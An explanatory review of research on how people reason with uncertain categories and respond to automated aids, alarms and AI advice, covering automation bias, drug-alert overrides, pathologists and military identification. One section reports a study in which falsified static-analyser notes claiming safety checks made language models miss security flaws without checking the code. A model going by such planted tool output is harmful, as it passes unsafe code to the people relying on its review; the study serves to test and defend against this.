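An experiment that infers neglect from an unchanged average may have missed a small effect. Murphy and Ross addressed this in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction* by designing problems in which a single answer shows how many possibilities a person used. In one, a child called Federico has drawn four striped squares and three black ones, and another child, Cyrus, has drawn four black squares. A new square is most likely Federico's. Someone who considers only Federico will predict stripes, while someone who considers both children will predict black, since seven of the eleven squares are black.

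In *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, Murphy, Chen and Ross used these problems to find out what makes people consider both children. When participants named the likeliest child and gave the probability for that child alone, 34% of their answers reflected both children. When they wrote down a probability for every child, 69% did. Telling people that one child was 67% likely and another 33% likely did not help, as only 32% of answers then reflected both. This test was small, with 15 people in each group.

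Carelessness doesn't fully explain the neglect. In another experiment, Murphy and colleagues showed participants several written lines of reasoning and asked which was correct. Participants chose the correct one 35% of the time and the one that considered only the most likely child 45% of the time. Even when two children were equally likely, about half the answers relied on just one of them.

Not everyone reasons this way. Murphy and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for miscounts and lucky guesses, people really combine the possibilities in about a quarter of answers. Many of these answers come from a minority who do so consistently.

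Konovalova and Le Mens (2018), in *Feature inference with uncertain categorization*, challenge the older evidence more directly. They re-examined the psychologist John Anderson's "rational model", in which people weigh every category by its probability. The model assumes that, within a category, knowing one feature doesn't help predict another. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari*, all the earlier experiments on the question had violated that assumption. Konovalova and Le Mens therefore invented mice and rats whose levels of two hormones satisfied the assumption. Participants saw an animal's level of one hormone and predicted the other, without being told the species.

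The rational model fitted the answers better than two rival models. When an animal could have been either species, people gave a level typical of mice or of rats and nothing in between, but how often they chose each species depended on how likely it was. The answers as a whole therefore took account of both species. Committing to one species was also sensible here, because hardly any animal had a level halfway between the two. A dispatcher who worked like this would plan for a clear road on most days and for ice on some, which is better than never planning for ice, but would still misjudge the risk each day.

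People may also do better when they don't reason deliberately. Chen, Ross and Murphy, in *Eyetracking Reveals Multiple-Category Use in Induction*, tracked people's eyes to measure their predictions of how an object would move, and found that people combined information from several categories.

### Rounding as a shortcut

Johnson and Hill offer a partial defence of digitization. Everyday reasoning often takes many steps, and keeping track of every possibility at each step may be more than a mind can manage. If people can follow only one possibility, they do best to follow the most likely one. One can add that most decisions are yes or no in the end. Whatever the probability, the dispatcher must either send the truck over the mountain or not.

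But the dispatcher can combine the possibilities into one overall risk before choosing, without deciding which possibility is true. By the rule used for the bag scanner, if an accident is 20 times as bad as a needless detour, the truck should take the detour whenever the risk is above 4.8%. The true risk of 13.4% is above that limit, but the rounded risk of 2% is below it, so a dispatcher who rounds would mistakenly send the truck onto the mountain.

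Rounding changes the decision only if an accident is between about 6.5 and 49 times as bad as a detour. Below that range, the truck should take the mountain road at either figure, and above it, the detour. The shortcut is harmless outside that range, which is probably why people can digitize for years without noticing. Murphy and colleagues likewise built their problems so that the two categories pointed to different answers, and they allow that the real world may be "friendlier".

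Treating the likelier possibility as certain fails badly when that possibility carries no risk. Suppose a valve is 95% likely to be shut, which would make an explosion impossible, and there is a 50% chance of an explosion if it is open. The true risk of an explosion is 2.5%. An engineer who assumes the valve is shut calculates the risk as zero, and will make the same decision however much damage an explosion would do, because zero times any loss is zero.

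Treating the likelier possibility as certain also fails when a conclusion depends on several uncertain judgments. Suppose an operator judges that a gas reading is accurate, that it comes from a leak, that the leak is in a particular pipe and that closing one valve will stop it. If each judgment has an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are right is 41%. An operator who treats each judgment as certain will act as if all four are right, when at least one is probably wrong.

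Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, found overconfidence of this kind at the US Army Research Institute. They asked 18 enlisted men to identify an enemy division, sometimes from information about the division itself and sometimes from information about one of its battalions or companies. The more steps between the information and the division, the more extreme the men's estimates were compared with the correct ones. Rounding would produce this result, but so would other shortcuts. In a separate experiment on reports from unreliable sources, 21 participants were generally too cautious and became overconfident only when the source was least reliable. People who rounded every report up to certain would have been overconfident throughout.

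Treating a probable belief as certain can even strengthen it. Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*, asked 225 people about two cancer tests that disagreed about a patient. One test had a better record, but only ten patients had taken both. Since nobody knew which test was right, participants should have slightly lowered their estimates of both tests' accuracy. A third of them raised their estimate for the better test and lowered it for the other, as though the better test had just been proved right. On average, they were only 76% sure that it was. An operator who did this with two gauges would grow more confident in the gauge they already trusted more each time the two disagreed, without ever finding out which was correct.

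Another third of the participants changed neither estimate, and only six lowered both. Changing neither was a small mistake, because the correct changes were only a few percentage points. Most of those who changed neither said it was wrong to revise the estimates until the patient's outcome was known.

### From the laboratory to the control room

The claim that green and red lights lead operators to treat the likelier possibility as certain depends on three further premises, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

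One premise is that reading a display resembles the laboratory task. Much like the dispatcher, Johnson and Hill's participants were given a 70% chance of one state of affairs and had to work out what would follow. But they answered only a few written problems, with no feedback and nothing at stake. Danger may matter a good deal, since Johnson and Hill cite a 2013 study by Zhu and Murphy in which people were more likely to consider several categories when these were threatening. *Category-based predictions*, by Ross and Murphy, found that people used only one possibility even when a story emphasised the uncertainty. According to Murphy and colleagues, however, the same work showed that people do consider a less likely possibility if they already associate it with the outcome. Most drivers associate ice with accidents, so the dispatcher may be less likely to forget the ice than the snail experiments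 suggest.

A second premise, that trained operators digitize as laypeople do, conflicts with the most direct test on professionals. In *Clinical expertise and reasoning with uncertain categories*, Hayes and Chen (2008) gave cases with an uncertain diagnosis to expert clinical psychologists, clinical psychology graduates and graduate students from other fields. Both clinical groups took the less likely diagnosis into account when they predicted what a patient would do. The other students ignored it, although they acknowledged that the diagnosis was uncertain. On cases outside psychology, all three groups considered only the most likely category. Johnson and Hill found no benefit from investing experience, but they relied on online participants' ratings of their own experience, which is a poor substitute for testing professional traders. An experienced plant operator may therefore resist digitization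 at the plant but still digitize about the stock market. A school secretary with a new scanner has no such experience.

The argument also assumes that a binary display makes digitization worse than a percentage would, which none of these experiments tested. A green light doesn't show how likely the other possibility is, which could make that possibility easier to forget. But stating the probabilities of the two possibilities made no difference in experiment 3A, in the children's drawings or in the stock market problem, and operators who get four alarm levels sometimes respond as if there were only two. Replacing a green light with "70% clear" might therefore change little by itself. In experiment 3B, people improved when they also had the chance of the outcome under each possibility, which the dispatcher would see as 2% and 40%. A system that has all these numbers could also calculate the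 overall chance and display it as 13.4%.

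## Acting on the machine's verdict without checking it

People also follow wrong signals because they don't check them, however reliable they think the signals are. To study this, researchers need to give people a second source of information that would reveal the machine's error, and see whether they use it.

### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Skitka tested whether people miss events because a machine is watching for them, or would have missed them anyway. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone, and a reset button when three gauges went into the red together. The flights contained 100 such events, about one every 40 seconds, and a gauge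 stayed in the red for only ten seconds.

Half the students had an automated aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and recommended a response. They knew that the map and gauges were always right and that the aid was not always right. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no message on six of them and a wrong instruction on the other six, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red when it wasn't.

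Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

The aid still did more good than harm overall. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting the first row from the last:

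| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which it failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students made about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the rest. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats every event as equally important. If the six missed events had been engine fires and the others routine radio calls, the aid would have done more harm than good.

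The unaided students' record on the 12 events looks too good, because they responded correctly to only 82% of the other 88 and had no way to tell the two sets of events apart. Scoring may explain part of this, because Skitka counted any response to the six unannounced events, right or wrong, as noticing. The same rule applied to both groups of students, so the large difference between them remains, but 0.18 probably makes the unaided students look better than they were.

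The questionnaire answers don't clearly support either of the usual explanations. If people use automation to save effort, the aided students should have found the work easier or had more attention for the joystick. They found the work just as difficult, reported trying just as hard and tracked the circle no better. However, the questions about effort covered only tracking and response speed, not checking the gauges.

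Trust is also hard to assess. The students as a group underrated the aid, but those who thought it made more mistakes followed fewer of its wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44). The table of results contradicts Skitka's text, which reverses the relationship and describes the most trusting students as making the fewest errors. These figures also don't establish that trust caused the errors, because the students gave their estimates after the flights, and anyone who had caught several wrong instructions would naturally report more of them.

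### Did they look at the gauges?

Skitka considers two explanations for why students followed instructions that the gauges contradicted. They may have acted without looking at the gauges, which Skitka calls short-circuited analysis, or they may have looked and discounted what they saw. A designer can address the first problem by putting the contrary evidence where people can't miss it, but a more prominent gauge won't help much if they look and discount it.

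Skitka wrote three scenarios in which a computer and some gauges disagreed, to test whether people overlook the gauges or discount them. Participants read what both sources indicated and how often each was right, so nobody could miss the gauge readings. If people still favoured the computer, they must be discounting the gauges.

In the aircraft scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the accuracy of the computer and of the gauges (50%, 80% or 90% for each) and the distance to the nearest airport. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average score was 0.01, close to the zero expected from people with no preference. When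 one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it, whether the airport was near or far.

Individual scores clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, and Skitka concludes that some people systematically prefer computers and others gauges. A simpler possible explanation is that students showed a preference only when the two sources were equally reliable, which would do no harm. The sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 versions. A student who followed the more reliable source in the other 12 would score +0.33 (6/18) by always choosing the computer in those six, or −0.33 by always choosing the gauges.

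The car scenario, with 69 students, also averaged close to zero (−0.01). One source said the engine was overheating and the driver should pull over, and the other said nothing was wrong. Students were more likely to follow a source when it was more reliable. In a safe neighbourhood, they also tended to follow whichever source told them to stop, but they showed no such tendency in a dangerous one.

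In the third scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant. For half of them, the computer called for an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal, and for the other half it was the reverse. Students strongly preferred shutting down. They followed the computer in about 68% of their choices when it called for a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges indicated one. The two groups' scores had opposite signs and cancelled out, so the average was 0.04, which again suggests no preference for the computer. These results support the claim that people don't favour computers as such, but not the claim that people simply follow the more reliable source.

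Skitka calls this preference an action bias, though it may be good judgement. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show none. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand and the two sources err independently, the odds of overheating are now

(0.80 / 0.20) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 4/9,

or a 31% chance. Under the cost rule used for the bag scanner, shutting down is right if an accident is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown. Overheating is much rarer than that in a real plant, so the chance would be lower, but a release of radiation is also far more than 2.25 times as bad as a few hours without electricity. The students leaned most strongly towards a shutdown in versions where a mistake could release radiation, as the rule recommends.

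A preference for action may also explain some of the errors in the flight task. The aid always prompted students to act, while the gauges usually indicated no action or a different one. Some students may have pressed the button because a needless press seemed less serious than a missed event.

Skitka concludes from the scenarios that people don't look at the gauges, but the evidence is indirect. Besides making the gauges visible, the scenarios removed the joystick, the ten-second limit and any experience of an aid that had been right many times in a row. Any of these could have made students in the flight task discount a gauge they had seen. To settle the question, researchers had to record what people looked at while they worked.

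### Looking without taking it in

Professional pilots also follow false warnings. In the 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens, flew simulated flights in which a message falsely reported an engine fire. Pilots shut the engine down even though the other engine readings showed no sign of fire. When they later explained their decisions, they tended to remember signs of fire that had never appeared.

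These false memories make it harder to tell whether the pilots looked. A pilot might never have checked the readings and later remembered ones that fit a fire, or might have glanced at them and seen signs of a fire because they expected one. An airline that asked its crews whether they had checked would therefore get unreliable answers. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although those who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

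Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute such errors mainly to attention. They argue that automation bias depends on processes similar to those behind complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system that usually works. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. They also argue that both automation bias and complacency result from the person, the situation and the automation acting together.

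Their theory is consistent with both of Skitka's main results, because the joystick competed with the gauges for attention in the flight task, while nothing competed with them in the scenarios. The theory also allows a third possibility, that people look at the right information but fail to take it in.

Later experiments with automated aids suggest that people follow a wrong aid in three different ways. Some had not checked all the readings they needed, some had checked them but discounted the ones that contradicted the aid, and others had looked straight at the contradictory readings without registering what they showed. So Skitka's explanation, that people don't look, accounts for only some of the errors.

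At a school entrance, a tablet that opened the X-ray image automatically might help a secretary who would otherwise never look at it. It would help less if the secretary saw a water bottle in the image but assumed the scanner had detected something else, or looked at the image while talking to the next pupil.

### Pathologists and an AI's estimate

Experts reading medical images always have the evidence against a wrong machine verdict in front of them, in the image itself. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Each expert judged the images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI program's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. The estimates came from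 a working program that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the others.

One method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer matching the AI's, while in 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to a right answer matching the AI's.

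By this measure, switching to the AI's side did slightly more harm than good. Yet with the AI, the average error in the experts' percentages fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can hold because most changes in an estimate don't cross the threshold. If the truth is 45%, an expert who moves from 70% to 50% is much more accurate but gives the same yes-or-no answer. A move from 24% to 26% may reverse the answer.

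The 7% can't be compared with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. Rosbach and colleagues calculated their figure as a share of all assisted judgements, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, while Skitka counted only the wrong instructions. The rate among pathologists who were right at first and then saw a wrong estimate must be higher than 7%.

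The AI may not have caused all 38 errors. Experts vary widely in these estimates, and some would probably have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without any help. Every expert saw the AI in the second round, so no group judged the images twice without it. Some of the improvement in average error could also have come from practice.

The researchers also looked for anchoring, the pull of an earlier figure on a later estimate. The assisted estimates were close to a weighted average:

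final estimate ≈ 0.55 × the expert's own estimate + 0.44 × the AI's estimate,

leaving out a constant. An expert who had said 20% alone and then saw the AI's figure of 40% would end up at about 29%. This expert would have crossed the 25% threshold by moving less than halfway towards the AI, without ever accepting its answer. A count of errors at the threshold would include this case alongside that of someone who copied the AI's figure without looking at the cells.

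Moving towards another estimate is often sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats giving advice a weight of about 50% as reasonable when the advice is independent and well meant. The formula may also overstate the AI's influence, because experts who ignored the AI would still have given second estimates close to its figures wherever both were near the truth. But the apparent influence was weaker, not absent, when the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the expert's unaided one, which suggests that at least part of it was real.

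The countdown increased the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48 and reduced the weight they gave their own from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could easily be chance. A countdown is also an odd substitute for a pathologist's usual time pressure, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

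More experienced experts moved less towards the AI's figure. So did those who had been more confident when working alone, although that effect was small. But once the AI was on the screen, experts who felt surer of an answer had generally moved further towards its figure. A hospital therefore couldn't treat confidence in the final answer as evidence that somebody had checked it.

Counts of help and harm also depend on who decides the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people recorded a decision about each medical image before and after they saw an AI's output, which avoids the two-week gap in the pathology study. According to the labels that came with the images, the AI's output led people to correct 184 wrong decisions and change 59 right ones to wrong, so 24% of these changes did harm. On the 27 images classed as unambiguous under an independent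 radiologist standard, people corrected 61 decisions and changed 40 from right to wrong by that standard, so 40% of the changes did harm.

### Checking an AI's figures against a table

A person can look carefully at the evidence and still accept a machine's error because they don't know enough to recognise it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for a given year and type of emission, supposedly from an AI, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, which had four wrong figures and three right ones.

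Workers judged about two-thirds of these figures correctly, and their accuracy depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of figures that appeared in the right place but broke a rule printed at the bottom of the screen. One figure was right for a technical reason few people would know, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

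Most workers evidently looked at the table, but many couldn't interpret it. If they had simply deferred to the AI, they would have accepted the technically correct figure and missed the swapped digits. Because no group worked without suggestions, the experiment can't show how many errors the AI's figure caused and how many came from the difficulty of the task.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether people disagree with the AI less when disagreeing takes more work. Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they accepted more of the AI's errors but also wrongly rejected fewer of its correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The extra work mainly made people less willing to disagree, although the paper's summary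 emphasises the harm. A school that required a written report each time a secretary overruled the scanner could expect fewer overrulings, both right and wrong.

Early experience of the AI had no noticeable effect. Workers whose first three figures were all wrong did about as well on the later tables as those whose first three were all right. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the about 1,200 workers who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts could explain this.

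A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference either. That result bears on an explanation for automation bias suggested in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), that online workers with no stake in the task had no incentive to check properly. The survey counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Where studies of experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the other studies used online workers.

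The bonus failed, but 75 pence for one worker in ten was a weak incentive. Expertise may matter more than motivation, because an expert can often see that the machine is wrong. But neither protects people fully, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts doing something close to their real job.

### Language models that rely on a scanning tool

Software companies now use language models to judge the findings of other software, which puts a machine in the operator's position. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw and gave them notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each flaw, the researchers had both the original code and the version programmers had fixed.

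The researchers falsified some of the notes. Some were false assurances, which claimed that flawed code contained a safety check it lacked, like a green light on a dangerous bag. Others were false alarms, which claimed that fixed code lacked a check it contained, like a red light on a safe bag. A model could refute either kind by reading the code. The researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a false note from the effect of having notes at all.

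False assurances reduced the share of flaws that one model, deepseek-chat, detected from 75% to 64%. False alarms instead raised the share of fixed code that it correctly passed as safe from 67% to 79%. Its answers suggest this happened because it checked alarms more often than assurances. After an alarm, it typically went to the operation in question, found the check and called the note a false positive. After an assurance, it more often repeated the claim and moved on. It disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms and 28% of its answers to false assurances.

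Liu and Gao then recorded a prediction and tested seven more models. In six of them, false assurances moved the verdicts further towards their claim than false alarms did. In four, false assurances significantly reduced the detection of flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's 11 model configurations. Some models flagged nearly all code as flawed whatever the notes claimed, so false alarms could add few errors.

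False assurances may be harder to refute than false alarms, since a model must establish that a check is missing from the code instead of finding one that is present. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the separate task of checking each note against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check it during the main task, which Liu and Gao call "a failure to look". Difficulty may still explain part of the difference, because the model refuted every false note about a piece of code more often when the notes were alarms than when they were assurances. It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so its resistance to false alarms partly reflects a readiness to reject warnings of any kind.

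Skitka gave much the same explanation for the students' errors, but people and models differed in one respect. In Skitka's scenarios, people showed no preference for the computer when they could see both sources. Liu and Gao tried something similar by printing the relevant line of code beside each note, so that a false assurance stood next to the line that contradicted it. The model still made no use of the contradiction unless the researchers asked it to check.

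Asking the model to check the assurances within the main task was also unreliable. When the researchers reworded the assurances as claims to verify, deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%, but on new code it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A separate checking step worked better. The researchers used one request to check every note against the code and a second to get a verdict, with the refuted notes labeled as refuted. On 300 new pairs of flawed and fixed code, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. For another model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

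## Ignoring alerts and rejecting good advice

Hospital software often warns doctors when they order two drugs that may interact, and doctors usually dismiss the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Clinicians who override this many warnings evidently don't treat each one as a fact, so anyone who thinks that operators read red lights as certainties has to explain why so many operators ignore them.

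### Doctors and drug warnings

An override isn't necessarily a mistake. If nine warnings in ten concern combinations that are harmless for the patient, a doctor who overrides eight in ten is, if anything, overriding too few. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, probably because the standards of judging differed as well as the doctors. Only five of the studies looked at what happened to patients. It is hard to tell from the reasons doctors entered, such as "Will monitor", whether they had thought about the warning.

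Some doctors who overrode alerts were clearly using facts about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers, for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts. They overrode 60% (845 of 1,412) when the patient had already taken such a painkiller, but only 4% (37 of 949) otherwise. They also overrode 30% of alerts for patients with the more severe form of the problem, compared with 39% for those with the milder form. Earlier use doesn't prove that a drug is safe for a patient.

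Other alerts have almost no effect. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the lowest of three alert grades, the reminder, stopped 517 of 52,146 prescriptions, or about 1%. The middle grade stopped 54% and the "mandatory" grade 97%, though the name suggests that doctors had little choice. Reminders covered low-risk matters, so ignoring most of them may have done no harm. But according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false alerts can make overriding automatic, and clinicians then overlook true alerts as well.

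### The cry-wolf effect

People respond slowly, or not at all, to alarms that have often been false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, so those who expected a quarter to be true answered about a quarter. The other 10% or so answered all or none.

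Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, wastes effort. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and the operator can't tell which. An operator who answers 25 at random will catch about six of the real dangers and make the right decision 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If a miss is so harmful that the operator ought to answer an alarm with a 25% chance of being true, the operator ought to answer all 100.

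In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues measured how quickly participants responded to warnings while tracking a target. Participants earned bonuses for accurate tracking and fast responses. They responded quickly when the warnings' positive predictive value was high, mostly slowly when it was low, and with a mixture of speeds in between. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that responses in this experiment were mostly fast at predictive values of 39% and above, and mostly slow at 25%.

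The point at which operators stop responding to alarms depends on the consequences of each kind of error, and is not a fixed feature of human psychology. Researchers often put it at a positive predictive value of 0.5. Wiczorek and colleagues, for instance, write that operators respond slowly or ignore alarms completely below that value. By the rule for the bag scanner, 0.5 is the limit at which a response stops being worthwhile if a miss and a needless response are equally bad. Manzey and colleagues made them equally bad in their experiment, where participants gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. Getty and colleagues rewarded speed, and found their participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties they gave.

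Getty's result is also evidence against belief digitization as a general explanation of how people treat alarms. A warning with a 39% chance of being true is probably false, and someone who treated it as certainly false would have had no reason to hurry.

In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system monitored containers of the finished product, and they could not check whether its alarms were correct. The system flagged 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the proportion of containers that were bad, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were correct. At 70% and 90%, 16 of the 21 students responded to nearly every alarm. At 50% and below, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 responded to some, and three responded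 to nearly all.

The students who ignored the alarms had good reason to. When an alarm was less than 50% likely to be true, no other policy earned more points, and ignoring alarms left more time for the sums. But in a real plant, a missed danger could easily be 20 times as bad as a needless inspection. Operators should then respond to alarms even if nine in ten are false.

### Compliance, reliance and the untested green light

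A person can distrust a red light and still trust a green one. Researchers therefore distinguish compliance (acting when the system signals) from reliance (doing nothing when it is silent or green), a distinction Manzey and colleagues credit to Joachim Meyer. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but never stopped responding to those that carried no information. These were hardest to ignore when they were built into the display participants were already reading.

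In principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value and reliance on the negative predictive value. A secretary who keeps finding water bottles in flagged bags has reason to doubt red lights but not green ones. Green lights become more trustworthy if the school lowers the threshold and accepts more false alarms. The students in the simulated plant reasoned this way. In the three groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, green lights were right 86% to 98% of the time, and all the students relied on them. Two students lost faith in green lights completely and treated nearly every one as an alarm, but only when green lights were right just 41% of the time.

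Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, summarize later evidence that false alarms reduce both reliance and compliance, while misses reduce only reliance. One possible reason is that false alarms are conspicuous and undermine trust in the whole system. Another is that reliance is easily lost, because people fear missing a danger and start checking at the least sign of unreliability.

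Wiczorek and Meyer tried to decide between these explanations. Their 72 students saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second, along with an automated verdict on whether it contained a 3. Students gained ten points for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and lost two for taking a second look. Half were told they were screening for cancer and saw red and green signals, while the rest were told they were sorting tissue and saw two shades of blue. In the cancer version, a system prone to false alarms made students re-check both kinds of signal often. Across the experiment, students re-checked "no target" signals more than "target" signals, even when both were right 80% of the time.

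Wiczorek and Meyer see this as evidence that the students feared missing something. But the difficulty of the pictures could also explain it. A student who glimpsed a 3 could confirm a "target" signal at once, but one second is too short to check that none of nine blurry digits is a 3.

Fewer false alarms do not always make an alerting system better. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiment, pilots were more accurate and did better on their other task when the alert threshold was lower, which means more false alarms but fewer misses. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that systems prone to misses harm performance enough to justify more false alarms.

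Outside the laboratory, people have far less chance to find out how reliable a green light is. Manzey and colleagues gave each student 100 practice trials with a buzzer after every wrong decision, then showed them the system's true record. A school secretary can check the system only by opening bags, usually the flagged ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 bags, most flagged bags are harmless and five weapons pass on green. If the secretary also opened one green-lit bag in every hundred, they would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. The secretary will therefore become less compliant with alerts within days, but may never learn whether their reliance on green lights is justified.

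### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

People also reject a machine's advice after forming their own view. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines algorithm aversion as discarding an algorithm in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence for relying on the algorithm. The armed forces have suffered from both algorithm aversion and its opposite. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice at the time favoured the automatic settings.

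Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten timed rounds they gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could change their answer after receiving it.

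People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% as knowledge and experience increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, automation bias among people with a little knowledge, and better judgement among the experienced. The measure can't fully support this interpretation. It shows who deferred most, but it counts switches to right and wrong advice alike, so it can't show who deferred too much.

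In the follow-up, Kahn and colleagues distinguished between correct and incorrect advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
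| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when it came | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The figures of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public understate how often wrong advice led people astray. They are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to find the right answer. In about half of those rounds, the advice was right. The estimates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public cover only rounds with wrong advice, and adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. Their margins of error, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap.

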